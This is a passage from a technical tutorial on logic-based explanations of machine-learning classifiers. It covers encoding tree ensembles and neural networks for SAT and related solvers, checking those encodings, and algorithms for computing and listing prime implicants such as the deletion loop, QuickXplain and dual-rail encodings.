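The forest's answer is "yes" if t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≥ 2, which in clauses is (t₁ ∨ t₂) ∧ (t₁ ∨ t₃) ∧ (t₂ ∨ t₃). The answer is "no" if at most one vote is "yes", which in clauses is (¬t₁ ∨ ¬t₂) ∧ (¬t₁ ∨ ¬t₃) ∧ (¬t₂ ∨ ¬t₃).

For a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70, trees 1 and 3 vote "yes", so the forest predicts heart disease. To test whether blocked arteries and chest pain (p ∧ r) are enough for this prediction, we add p, r and the three "no" clauses to the ten clauses in the table. The first clause of tree 1 makes t₁ true, so t₂ and t₃ must be false. With t₃ false, (¬q ∨ ¬p ∨ t₃) requires q to be false and (q ∨ ¬r ∨ t₃) requires q to be true. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, so blocked arteries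 and chest pain together guarantee the prediction. Neither is enough alone, because the forest predicts "no" if the patient lacks either one.

Writing the vote as clauses over the tree variables alone is only practical for small forests. If a forest of 100 trees needs 51 votes for a "yes", then every group of 50 trees must contain a "yes" vote, which takes about 10²⁹ clauses. Ji and Darwiche note that any CNF for a majority vote is exponentially large unless it has auxiliary variables. With them, the vote can be counted step by step. Let rᵢ,ⱼ be true if at least j of the first i trees vote "yes". Then

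rᵢ,ⱼ ↔ rᵢ₋₁,ⱼ ∨ (tᵢ ∧ rᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁)

because the first i trees reach j votes either without tree i or with its help. For 100 trees and 51 votes, this *sequential counter* needs 5,100 variables and about 20,000 clauses. Izza and Marques-Silva use a different construction based on sorting. One of their forests, with 100 trees and only four features, became a CNF with 8,068 variables and 16,776 clauses.

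With more than two classes, each tree needs a variable for every class, and exactly one of them is true. To show that the prediction can change, the solver has to find a rival class that beats the predicted one. With M trees, a rival has strictly more votes exactly when the number of trees that vote for it plus the number that do not vote for the predicted class is at least M + 1. If the rival wins ties, the sum only needs to reach M. This gives one counting constraint per rival, but Izza and Marques-Silva reduce them to two by letting the solver choose one rival among those that win ties and one among those that lose them.

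Boosted trees, such as those trained by the XGBoost library, sum real-valued leaf weights instead of votes. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) brings majority forests, weighted forests and boosted trees into one framework, where each leaf has a class and a weight. It handles the weights with MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy all the hard clauses while maximising the total weight of the literals it makes true. In the paper's example, a model with six small trees classifies iris flowers. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, the species setosa scores 0.72284. With only that length fixed, versicolor can score at most 0.64125 and virginica always scores −0.41645, so the petal length alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction.

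### Linear and naive Bayes models

A linear classifier over yes/no features is a single threshold constraint, with a weighted sum on one side and a constant on the other. A naive Bayes classifier has the same form. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, derive this form by taking the logarithm of the odds, which turns a product of probabilities into a sum with one term per feature.

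Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and that features x and y are each true with probability 0.8 for "yes" cases and 0.2 for "no" cases. Each then adds 2 to the base-2 log-odds of "yes" if true and subtracts 2 if false. A third feature, z, is true with probability 2/3 for "yes" cases and 1/3 for "no" cases, so it adds or subtracts 1. The classifier answers "yes" if the total is at least 0, that is, if 4x + 4y + 2z ≥ 5, where true is 1 and false is 0. Any two true features reach this threshold and no single one does, so the prime implicants are xy, xz and yz. The classifier therefore computes the majority vote of the three features, even though z has a smaller weight.

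A single constraint of this kind can be checked without a solver. To test xz, we give the free feature y its worst value, which makes the sum 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, still at least 0. If the constraint is part of a larger formula, a *pseudo-Boolean* solver accepts the weighted sum directly, while a plain SAT solver needs it encoded as clauses, for instance with a counter that tracks partial sums. For real-valued features, *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) uses linear programming. The fixed values, the permitted range of every other feature and the negated prediction are all linear constraints, so a linear-programming solver can determine in polynomial time whether any point satisfies them.

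### Binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron outputs one of two values. A neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum plus a constant, the bias, is at least 0. Since −x equals ¬x − 1 when x is 0 or 1, a weight of −1 becomes a negated literal and raises the threshold by one. The neuron x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0, for example, becomes

x₄ ↔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2)

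where x₄ is the neuron's output. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, use this constraint to illustrate their solver's input format. The outputs of one layer are the literals in the next layer's constraints. In the last layer, pairwise comparisons of the class scores determine which class wins.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gave the first exact Boolean encoding of this kind. The networks it encodes also rescale each sum with real-valued parameters, but the sum is an integer, so rounding the threshold up to an integer doesn't change the neuron's output. In one example, where neuron values are −1 or 1, the condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27 becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1. The difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron is off only if x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. The neuron therefore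 reduces to the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.

Counting constraints make these encodings large. Yang and colleagues report that networks with only a few hundred neurons can need millions of variables and clauses. Some solvers work on the counting constraints directly, without translating them. In the example, such a solver sets x₄ to true once two of the three literals are true. A pseudo-Boolean solver needs two constraints per neuron, according to *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). For the example, they are x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ + 2¬x₄ ≥ 2, which has an effect only if x₄ is true, and ¬x₁ + x₂ + ¬x₃ + 2x₄ ≥ 2, which has an effect only if x₄ is false.

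### Networks with real-valued weights

The rounding step does not work for an ordinary network. Its neurons often use the ReLU function, which outputs the weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the next layer receives a real number. A feature can matter at any value, so there is no short list of thresholds for building intervals. Floating-point arithmetic can be written as a Boolean circuit, but one 32-bit multiplication takes thousands of gates, and even a small network performs thousands of multiplications.

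The usual choice is a solver that handles linear arithmetic. Rocha Filho and colleagues write each ReLU neuron as a set of constraints for mixed integer programming. They split the weighted sum into x − s, where x is the output, s is the amount by which the sum falls below zero, and neither is negative. A variable u, which is 0 or 1, forces x to be 0 when u = 1 and s to be 0 when u = 0. A sum of −3 gives x = 0, s = 3 and u = 1, while a sum of 2 gives x = 2, s = 0 and u = 0. Once u is fixed for every neuron, only linear constraints remain, so the hard part is choosing among up to 2ⁿ combinations of u values for n neurons.

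The alternative is an SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories), which combines the search of a SAT solver with a procedure for another kind of reasoning, here linear arithmetic. In both cases, the test for an explanation fixes some of the features, adds the constraints of the network and the negated prediction, and checks that no solution exists.

### Signs of a wrong encoding

An incorrect encoding usually produces explanations that look normal, so the encoding has to be tested against the model before use. For each sampled input, the test fixes all the features and makes two solver calls, the first with the output o equal to the model's prediction and the second with the opposite value. The first call should be satisfiable and the second unsatisfiable. With up to about 20 yes/no features, one can check every input, since there are at most about a million.

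If the second call is satisfiable, the encoding is too loose, and the solver will find counterexamples that don't exist and keep features that don't matter. If the first call is unsatisfiable, the encoding excludes a real input, and explanations may guarantee a prediction that the model doesn't always make. In the extreme case, T contradicts itself, so every test is unsatisfiable and even the empty term looks like an implicant. A quick check is to fix no features and test whether both outputs are possible, as they should be unless the model is constant.

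Random samples often miss errors at the boundaries, so the samples should include values exactly at the thresholds. In the iris examples of Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, the XGBoost trees test whether a value is *less than* the threshold, whereas the scikit-learn forest tests whether it is *less than or equal*. Confusing the two changes the path of every input that lies exactly on a threshold. The voting rule can also differ from the textbook version. Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify scikit-learn's forests because the library averages the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes. If three trees give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, "yes" wins the vote two to one, but the average is 0.4, so the library predicts "no".

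Rounding causes disagreements that are harder to find. XGBoost adds its leaf values as 32-bit numbers. *TreeWalker* (2026) describes a program that adds them in 64 bits, and its sums were closer than XGBoost's to the exact result on all 117,096 rows audited. But the more accurate sum is wrong for an explanation if it ranks two nearly equal classes differently from the deployed model. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) requires the verifier to match both the precision and the exact formula of the deployed software, including whether it divides by the number of trees before or after adding.

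Low precision also creates ties. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), rounding the output scores of two language models to BF16, a format with eight significant binary digits, put 132 records of an income dataset exactly on the decision threshold for one model and 177 for the other. With FP16, which has eleven digits, the counts were 10 and 26.

The encoding needs an explicit rule for ties, and it must match the model's own rule. With five trees and three classes, for example, a vote of two, two and one leaves two classes tied for first. Ji and Darwiche let such an input belong to both classes, while Izza and Marques-Silva pick the class that comes first in a fixed order. The two rules differ by only one unit in a counting constraint, so they are easy to get wrong. PyXAI's developers confirmed that their tool had mishandled evenly split votes in two-class forests, which led to incorrect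 explanations in some cases, and they have since corrected it.

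## Finding one prime implicant by repeated satisfiability checks

An input written as a term is already an implicant, so we can find a sufficient reason by removing its unnecessary literals. The procedures below explain a "yes" answer using the model's encoding T, where o represents the answer.

### The deletion loop

The simplest method goes through the literals once:

```
S = all literals of the input
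for each literal l of the input, in a chosen order:
    call the solver on T, ¬o and the literals of S except l
    if the formula is unsatisfiable, remove l from S
return S
```

If the call is satisfiable, the solver's assignment describes an input that fits the remaining literals and still gets a "no", so l has to stay. For the loan applicant with x = y = z = 1, the loop takes three calls in either of these orders:

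| Order | Literal tested | Literals held fixed | Refused applicant found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | y, z | none | drop x |
| | y | z | 101 | keep y |
| | z | y | 010 | keep z |
| z, y, x | z | x, y | none | drop z |
| | y | x | 100 | keep y |
| | x | y | 010 | keep x |

The first run returns yz and the second returns xy. Both are prime implicants.

The loop needs only one pass over the literals, even though S may shrink after it keeps a literal. Suppose the loop kept l because S without l was not an implicant, and let F be the set it returns. F without l is a subset of S without l. If F without l were an implicant, adding literals to it would give another implicant, so S without l would have been one too, which contradicts the test. Every literal in F is therefore necessary. F is an implicant because the loop drops a literal only when the remaining ones still force the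 decision.

The proof uses only the fact that adding elements preserves the property. Marques-Silva and Janota (2014), in *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, call such a property, for example "has at least K elements", a *monotone predicate*. They show that many problems on Boolean formulas can be reduced to finding a minimal set that satisfies such a predicate. The same algorithms therefore work for prime implicants, prime implicates and minimal contradictory sets of clauses. They don't work for δ-sufficient reasons, because adding elements to a δ-sufficient set can make it no longer δ-sufficient.

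The n calls share almost all their clauses, so starting the solver from scratch each time would be wasteful. Most solvers can load T once and then take a list of *assumptions*, which are literals that must be true during one call only. Clauses that the solver learns in one call follow from T, so they remain valid in the next. If ¬o is also an assumption, the same loaded formula works for both decisions and for every input. Adding each kept literal as a permanent clause is harmless within one explanation, but if the same solver then explains another input, the old clauses can rule out genuine counterexamples and make necessary features look unnecessary.

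### Learning more from each call

The loop uses only the yes-or-no outcome of each call, but after an unsatisfiable call the solver can also return an unsatisfiable core. Every literal outside the core can be dropped at once, as z was earlier for the applicant xyz, when the core contained x and y but not z. The loop then has to test only the literals in the core. With 50 features and a first core of 12 literals, this takes at most 13 calls instead of 50, and every later unsatisfiable call may shrink the set further.

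The drawback is that the user no longer chooses which literals survive, because that now depends on the core the solver returns. For the same applicant, the core could just as well have contained y and z.

A satisfiable call can also make a later call unnecessary. Suppose the current set is xy, and the solver shows that y is necessary by returning the refused applicant 100. Restoring y to 1 and flipping x gives 010, whom the bank also refuses, so x is necessary too. This check takes one run of the classifier and no solver call. Whether the trick, called *model rotation*, works depends on which applicant the solver returns. If it had returned 101, the flipped applicant would have been 011, who gets the loan, and x would still need its own test.

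### Dropping many literals with one call

If a model has 1,000 features and only five of them matter for a decision, the plain loop uses 995 calls to drop literals one at a time. Other methods test whole groups of literals at once.

*Binary search* finds the longest prefix of a list of n literals that can be dropped as a whole. If a prefix can be dropped, so can every shorter one, so about log₂ n calls are enough to find the longest. The next literal is necessary, so the method keeps it and repeats the search on the rest of the list until the kept literals force the decision by themselves. It returns the same term as the deletion loop does for the same list. With the list x, y, z, the longest prefix that can be dropped is x, so y is necessary, and searching the rest of the list shows that z is too.

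Junker (2004) developed *QuickXplain* for systems of conflicting constraints. The algorithm divides the list recursively. In the version below, B holds the literals currently fixed, and L is the list still to be shrunk.

```
QX(B, L, test):
    if test is true and B is an implicant, return the empty set
    if L has one literal, return L
    split L into a first half L1 and a second half L2
    M2 = QX(B + L1, L2, true)
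    M1 = QX(B + M2, L1, true if M2 is not empty, otherwise false)
    return M1 + M2
```

The first call is QX(empty set, all literals, false). Whether B is an implicant takes one solver call, and if it is, all of L goes at once. The flag *test* prevents the algorithm from repeating a test whose outcome it already knows. For the list x, y, z, the solver tests three terms:

1. x alone is not enough.
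2. xy is enough, so z goes.
3. y alone is not enough, so x stays.

QuickXplain returns xy, whereas the deletion loop returned yz for the same list. QuickXplain tries to drop the end of the list first, so it returns what the deletion loop would return for the reversed list.

The pseudocode assumes that the empty term is not an implicant. If a model outputs "yes" for every input, the pseudocode would return a one-literal explanation, although no feature affects the output. One extra satisfiability check at the start, with no features fixed, prevents this.

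With n literals at the start and k in the answer, Junker's algorithm needs at most 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k calls. Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov (2013), in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae*, propose a *progression* method that tries to drop one literal, then two, then four, and so on. When a drop fails, it uses binary search to find the necessary literal in the failed group and starts again from one. The table gives approximate maximum numbers of calls:

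| Method | Maximum calls | n = 1,000, k = 5 | n = 1,000, k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion loop | n | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Binary search | k log₂ n | 50 | 5,000 |
| QuickXplain | 2k log₂(n/k) + 2k | 86 | 2,000 |
| Progression | 2k log₂(1 + n/k) | 77 | 1,585 |

QuickXplain's upper bound on solver calls falls below n, the number the plain loop makes, once the prime implicant has fewer than an eighth of the literals. For this reason, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proposes QuickXplain for models with many features and short explanations. If every literal is necessary, QuickXplain takes about twice as many calls as the plain loop, while progression takes the same number as the plain loop.

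Whether these savings appear in practice depends on how many unnecessary literals remain after using cores. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the methods on a closely related task, finding a minimal contradictory subset of clauses, using formulas from the 2011 SAT Competition and a limit of one hour each. Even with cores and model rotation added, QuickXplain did much worse than the best deletion-based program, and progression did better than both. QuickXplain performs worst when nearly all the clauses left to test are necessary, as they were here because cores had already removed most of the unnecessary ones.

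Running time also depends on how hard each call is. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) notes that every free feature enlarges the space the solver has to search. The deletion loop begins with calls in which almost all features are fixed, while the group methods free hundreds of features in their first few calls. A group method that makes a tenth as many calls can therefore still be slower if those calls are hard enough.

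### Formulas already in CNF

If the model is a CNF over the input variables only, counting literals can replace the solver calls. An implicant must then contain a literal from every clause, so a literal in the current set S is necessary if and only if some clause contains it and no other literal in S.

The loan rule can be written as (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z), with x = y = z = 1. The first clause has one true literal, y, so y must stay. The second has two, x and z, so x can be removed. Then z is the only true literal left in the second clause, so z must stay, and the prime implicant is yz. The same counting explains either answer of a decision tree, since the tree's paths give a CNF of this kind for both.

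The shortcut does not carry over to encodings with auxiliary variables, because their prime implicants are not those of the model.

Déharbe, Fontaine and colleagues (2013), in *Computing prime implicants*, study how to find a prime implicant for formulas with millions of clauses. Their first algorithm keeps a counter of true literals for each clause and an index from each literal to its clauses. It runs in time linear in the total length of the formula because it handles each literal occurrence a fixed number of times. But the counters and index take memory, and the solver already stores similar data.

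Modern SAT solvers *watch* two literals in every clause and look at the clause again only when one of those two becomes false. The second algorithm reuses these pairs. It starts from the satisfying assignment and works as follows:

1. In every clause, replace false watched literals by true ones where possible. If a clause has only one true literal, mark that literal as required.
2. Remove any unmarked literal. No test is necessary, because every clause that contains it has another true literal.
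3. In each clause that was watching the removed literal, look for another true literal to watch. If there is none, mark the other watched literal as required.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only marked literals remain.

In the loan rule example, step 1 marks y as required. When x is removed, the clause (x ∨ z) has no unwatched literal to replace x, so z becomes required as well.

This algorithm is also linear if each search for a new literal resumes where the previous search of that clause stopped. Otherwise, the algorithm scans long clauses repeatedly. Storing the position cut the time on some examples from 240 seconds to less than one.

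Fewer literals also need testing if the solver found the assignment itself. A solver guesses some values and deduces the others. It deduces a literal when all other literals of some clause are false. Only that literal satisfies the clause, so it belongs to every prime implicant within the assignment, and only guessed literals can be removed.

Déharbe and colleagues tested both algorithms in the Sat4j solver on 52 industrial formulas from circuit debugging. Sat4j could load 36 of them into two gigabytes of memory. The median formula had 1.2 million variables and 0.9 million clauses. An older quadratic version in Sat4j could not handle formulas of this kind. The watched-literal algorithm took a median of 0.30 seconds, and the counter-based algorithm took 0.58. On the formula where their times differed most, the watched-literal algorithm took 0.49 seconds and the counter-based algorithm took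 8.9. The counter-based algorithm was faster on eight formulas but ran out of memory on one, which the watched-literal algorithm finished in 3.5 seconds.

Solvers that produce many implicants sometimes minimize them less thoroughly to save time. The method in *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses* (2024) checks only the other watched literal of each clause and does not search for a replacement. Its terms are always implicants but may not be prime.

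### The order of the literals decides the explanation

Three of the six orders for the loan applicant lead to yz and the other three to xy. In general, the deletion loop can return any prime implicant P that agrees with the input. If the loop tests the literals outside P first, it can drop all of them, because P remains in the set, and then it must keep all of P.

The deletion order therefore affects what a reader learns from the explanation. A literal tested first survives only if every reason for the decision contains it. If a bank always tests an applicant's sex first, its explanations will omit sex whenever some reason does not include it, even if other reasons do. Such an explanation is correct, but it is only one of several. An auditor who wants to know whether sex can play a part should test it last, though only the full list of reasons gives a complete answer.

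Junker designed QuickXplain to handle such preferences. The user ranks the constraints by importance, and the algorithm returns an explanation that favours the most important ones. The most important literals must come at the start of the list for QuickXplain and at the end for the deletion loop. Cores can override the ranking, as with z in the example above, so a user who cares about preferences should use cores sparingly.

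Without a preference among features, people usually choose an order that aims for a short explanation, though no ordering that is quick to compute guarantees the shortest. Most work on orders concerns neural networks on images, where every pixel is a feature. Tools for these networks usually prove a weaker statement, in which the free pixels may vary only within a small distance ε of their original values. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this weaker property is also monotone, so one pass of the loop is still enough.

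*VeriX* (2022) orders the pixels by *sensitivity*, which it measures by deleting or inverting each pixel in turn and recording how much the network's confidence changes. It tests the least sensitive pixels first. On the first ten test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this order gave more sensible explanations than the 100 random orders tried for each image.

However, deleting a pixel changes it by much more than ε allows. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, which lets each pixel vary by up to ε while the others stay fixed and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It checks the pixels with the highest bounds first, since varying them can lower the score the least. Explanations for GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, became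 38% smaller.

A good order also makes group tests more effective, because it puts the droppable pixels next to each other. VeriX+ tests half of the list at once and splits that half again if the test fails. This returns the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one in the same order. It takes only two calls if no pixel matters, but about 50% more calls than one-by-one testing if all of them do. Wu and colleagues also tried a version of QuickXplain, which gave smaller explanations but took longer.

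The order in which the solver checks the other classes also matters. For a network that recognises ten digits, it may take nine solver calls to prove that no other digit can become the prediction, but finding one that can is enough to show that a pixel must stay in the explanation. VeriX+ therefore starts with the classes that have the highest scores after the predicted one.

For CNF formulas, *Computing Short SAT Implicants via Ising/QUBO Encodings* (2026) avoids choosing an order by minimising an energy function whose minimum gives a shortest implicant within the assignment.

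### Parallel checks and calls without an answer

Izza and colleagues note that the standard algorithms are mostly sequential, which is a serious obstacle when a network has thousands of inputs and each solver call is slow. Testing the removal of every literal separately, in parallel, identifies the literals that must stay, but those that can be removed individually cannot always be removed together.

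With n processors, each can free a different literal of the full input, keep the others fixed, and check whether the decision can change. If freeing l lets it change, then l belongs to every sufficient reason, because a reason without l would consist only of the fixed literals, and these don't guarantee the decision. All such literals can go into the explanation immediately. For the loan applicant, y is the only such literal.

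Either of the other two literals, x and z, can be removed on its own, since yz and xy are both implicants. Removing both leaves only y, which doesn't guarantee the loan. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) states the general rule that several features may each be irrelevant alone but critical together. A program that tests each literal separately and then drops all those that pass can therefore return explanations too short to guarantee the prediction.

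Binary search is easier to run in parallel. One processor halves the stretch of the list that contains the next necessary literal with each call, while 31 processors can test 31 cut-off points at once and divide the stretch into 32 parts. Finding that literal among 1,024 features then takes two rounds of calls instead of ten. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses a similar parallel search to find minimal sets of features whose change can flip a decision, which is also a monotone problem. Vidal, Felfernig and colleagues parallelise QuickXplain in *Explanations for over-constrained problems using QuickXPlain with speculative executions* by starting calls before it is clear that the recursion will need them.

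FAME finds groups of pixels that are safe to drop together. It replaces the network with linear bounds, which show how much each pixel could reduce the lead of the predicted class. Suppose the lead is at least 5 points, and three pixels could reduce it by at most 1, 2 and 4 points. Dropping the first two is safe because together they reduce the lead by at most 3 points, but dropping all three could reduce it by 7. FAME adds pixels to the group greedily while their total possible reduction stays within the lead, then recomputes the bounds and repeats. It then tests the remaining pixels individually.

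The linear bounds overestimate the possible damage, so FAME can keep pixels that an exact solver would drop. Running VeriX+ on the remaining pixels gives a minimal explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME without this final step to VeriX+ alone. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7.4 seconds per image and kept an average of 322 pixels, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and kept 338. On a fully connected network for the same images, FAME was ten times faster but kept 333 pixels, compared with 313 for VeriX+.

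Exact solvers may also reach their time limit on a large network without an answer. Keeping the literal after a timeout is safe because the explanation remains valid, though it may not be minimal. Treating the timeout as "unsatisfiable" would remove the literal, and the remaining literals might not guarantee the decision.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives an example of keeping a feature whenever the verifier times out, using a small network with nine features trained on breast cancer data. The verifier proved that features 1 to 5 and feature 8 could be dropped, found a counterexample for feature 6, and ran out of time on features 7 and 9. The explanation therefore contained features 6, 7 and 9, although only feature 6 had been shown to be necessary.

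Their alternative puts undecided features in a separate group and leaves them free during later tests. With feature 7 free, the verifier found counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The new explanation has four features instead of three, but it separates the one undecided feature from the three for which the verifier found a change in prediction. Fixing all four still guarantees the prediction.

Their program, FaVeX, also saves time by reusing work between calls, much as an incremental SAT solver does. To prove that a prediction can't change, the verifier splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are active, and FaVeX reuses the splits from earlier proofs. It begins with group tests, each with a tenth of the normal time limit. Once a group has shrunk to a single feature and the test on that feature fails, FaVeX tests all remaining features one by one. By then most of the droppable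 features are gone, so further group tests would mostly fail.

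## Listing all prime implicants with a SAT solver

Each run of a shrinking procedure returns one prime implicant. The obvious way to list them all is to repeat the run and exclude whatever has already turned up:

1. Ask the solver for an input that gets a "yes". If none is left, stop.
2. Shrink the input to a prime implicant and print it.
3. Add a *blocking clause*, which is the negation of that prime implicant, and return to step 1.

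On the loan rule, (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z), this loop can miss a prime implicant. Suppose the solver first returns the applicant 111, and the shrinking step reduces it to xy. The blocking clause (¬x ∨ ¬y) excludes the applicants 110 and 111. If the solver then returns 011 and the shrinking step reduces it to ¬xz, the clause (x ∨ ¬z) excludes 001 and 011. No approved applicant is left, so the loop stops without finding yz.

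The loop misses yz because the term fits only two applicants, 011 and 111, and the blocking clauses for the other two terms had already excluded both. Whether the loop finds every term depends on how the applicants happen to shrink. If 011 had shrunk to yz, the applicant 001 would still have been available, and the loop would have found all three prime implicants. On a larger model, the gap would be hard to notice because every printed term is correct. The solver's final "unsatisfiable" proves only that the printed terms cover every approved input, but it is easily mistaken for proof that the list is complete.

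For some purposes a cover is enough. *Implementing Efficient All Solutions SAT Solvers* (Toda and Soh, 2015) surveys programs for AllSAT, the task of producing terms whose OR is equivalent to a given formula. The loop does this correctly, but an AllSAT solver used to explain decisions gives a correct DNF with some of the reasons missing.

### Two variables for each input

The loop fails because a blocking clause excludes inputs, while the goal is to exclude a term and leave the inputs it covers available to other terms. The repair is to have the solver search for terms instead of inputs. The *dual-rail encoding* does this with two variables for every input x, written x⁺ and x⁻ here:

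| x⁺ | x⁻ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | the term contains x |
| 0 | 1 | the term contains ¬x |
| 0 | 0 | the term leaves x unset |
| 1 | 1 | impossible, because of the added clause (¬x⁺ ∨ ¬x⁻) |

Since an implicant of a CNF over the input variables needs a literal from every clause, we can replace x by x⁺ and ¬x by x⁻ throughout the CNF. The loan rule, (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ z), becomes

(x⁻ ∨ y⁺) ∧ (x⁺ ∨ z⁺)

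together with the three clauses that rule out contradictory pairs. This formula has seven models, which are the seven implicants of the loan rule: xy, ¬xz, yz, xyz, xy¬z, ¬xyz and ¬x¬yz. A model is *minimal* if no other model makes only some of its true variables true. Removing a literal from a term turns one true variable false, so the minimal models are the prime implicants. Here they are:

- x⁺ and y⁺ true, which is xy
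- x⁻ and z⁺ true, which is ¬xz
- y⁺ and z⁺ true, which is yz

The blocking clause for xy is now (¬x⁺ ∨ ¬y⁺). It excludes xy and the longer terms xyz and xy¬z, but not yz. If the solver returns a minimal model each time, the loop finds all three prime implicants and stops when every remaining term either shares no literal with some clause or contains a prime implicant already found.

A solver can find a minimal model in a single call if it always tries false first when it guesses. Every true variable in the model was then deduced from false ones. A model whose true variables were a proper subset of these would have all the same variables false, so the same deductions would make the same variables true, a contradiction. Many solvers instead use progress saving, which tries the value a variable had before the last backtrack. The user has to switch this off, or the model may not be minimal and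 the loop may print terms that are not prime.

An encoding from 2014 builds minimality into the formula by requiring every true dual-rail variable to be the only true one in some clause. This is the condition that makes a literal of a CNF implicant necessary. For the loan rule, it means that x⁺ and z⁺ cannot both be true, that x⁻ and y⁺ cannot both be true, and that y⁻ and z⁻ must be false because they occur in no clause. The formula now has exactly three models, one per prime implicant, so an ordinary program for listing models can list them. However, the encoding can be large. If a literal occurs in 1,000 clauses, its condition has 1,000 alternatives, most of which need their own auxiliary variable.

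Other methods for finding implicants also represent each variable with a pair of variables. *Computing Short SAT Implicants via Ising/QUBO Encodings* uses the same pairs but adds a penalty to the energy when both variables are 1, instead of forbidding that combination with a clause. Liem and Dubslaff, who work with decision diagrams, use one variable to record whether x occurs in the term and another to record its sign. All four combinations are allowed, but two of them mean that x is absent, because the sign of an absent variable is irrelevant.

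### Prime implicants and prime implicates determine each other

The rule of one literal per clause also connects prime implicants to prime implicates. A *hitting set* of a family of sets shares at least one element with every set in the family, and it is minimal if no element can be dropped. Any function is equivalent to the AND of its prime implicates, so its prime implicants are the minimal hitting sets of its prime implicates, leaving out those that contain both a variable and its negation. Likewise, the prime implicates are the minimal hitting sets of the prime implicants, because a clause that shares no literal with some prime implicant can be false on an input for which the function is true.

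The loan rule has the prime implicates ¬x ∨ y, x ∨ z and y ∨ z. The term xy hits all three, sharing y with the first, x with the second and y with the third. Conversely, the clause x ∨ z hits the prime implicants xy, ¬xz and yz, sharing x with the first and z with the other two.

Negating a prime implicate of f gives a prime implicant of ¬f, as used above for refused applicants. We can therefore list the prime implicates of f by using a program to list the prime implicants of ¬f and negating each result.

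The prime implicants can be found from any CNF over the inputs that is equivalent to the function, even if it lacks some prime implicates. For example, the two-clause CNF of the loan rule is enough, although it lacks y ∨ z. The set of clauses in such a CNF is called a *cover*.

### Listing without a CNF

Most learned models don't come with a short CNF over their features. The CNF of a random forest has auxiliary variables, and the prime implicants of that CNF are not those of the forest. *Prime Compilation of Non-Clausal Formulae*, by Previti, Ignatiev and colleagues (2015), presented two algorithms that find a cover during the search. According to the paper, earlier methods for formulas in arbitrary form could handle at most a few hundred variables.

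Both algorithms keep a dual-rail formula H that describes the terms that are still possible. H starts with only the clauses that rule out contradictory pairs. In each round, the algorithm uses H to find a possible term, and from it finds either a new prime implicant, which it blocks, or a new prime implicate, with which every later term must share a literal. The list is complete when H becomes unsatisfiable.

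One algorithm takes a minimal model of H in each round. It tests the resulting term against the original model, using the encoding with auxiliary variables and the negated answer. If the test is unsatisfiable, the term is a prime implicant. Otherwise the solver returns an input that fits the term and gets a "no". The algorithm shrinks this input to a reason for the "no" and adds the negation of that reason to H as a clause. A possible run on the loan rule looks like this:

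| Round | Term | Outcome of the test | Clause added to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 100 is refused, because of x¬y | x⁻ ∨ y⁺ |
| 2 | ¬x | 010 is refused, because of ¬x¬z | x⁺ ∨ z⁺ |
| 3 | xy | prime implicant | ¬x⁺ ∨ ¬y⁺ |
| 4 | ¬xz | prime implicant | ¬x⁻ ∨ ¬z⁺ |
| 5 | yz | prime implicant | ¬y⁺ ∨ ¬z⁺ |
| 6 | none | stop | |

The algorithm doesn't need to shrink the terms it prints. If a shorter version of xy were an implicant, it would hit every prime implicate found so far and contain no printed term. It would then be a smaller model of H, which is impossible because the solver returned a minimal one.

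The other algorithm takes a *maximal* model, to which no further literal can be added. The solver finds one by guessing true first. Usually the term sets every variable, so it is an ordinary input, and running the classifier on it once gives the answer. The algorithm then shrinks the input to a reason for that answer:

| Round | Term | Answer | Shrunk to | Clause added to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
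| 1 | xyz | yes | xy | ¬x⁺ ∨ ¬y⁺ |
| 2 | ¬xyz | yes | ¬xz | ¬x⁻ ∨ ¬z⁺ |
| 3 | x¬yz | no | x¬y | x⁻ ∨ y⁺ |
| 4 | ¬xy¬z | no | ¬x¬z | x⁺ ∨ z⁺ |
| 5 | yz | yes | yz | ¬y⁺ ∨ ¬z⁺ |
| 6 | none | | | |

The first two rounds match the run in which the simple loop missed yz, but this algorithm continues and finds yz in round 5. The term yz leaves x unset because H blocks both x and ¬x. Adding x would complete the printed term xy, and adding ¬x would complete the printed term ¬xz. Every applicant who fits yz therefore fits one of these two terms, so the answer must be "yes" and needs no test. Quine's proof that the consensus method finds every prime implicant uses the same step.

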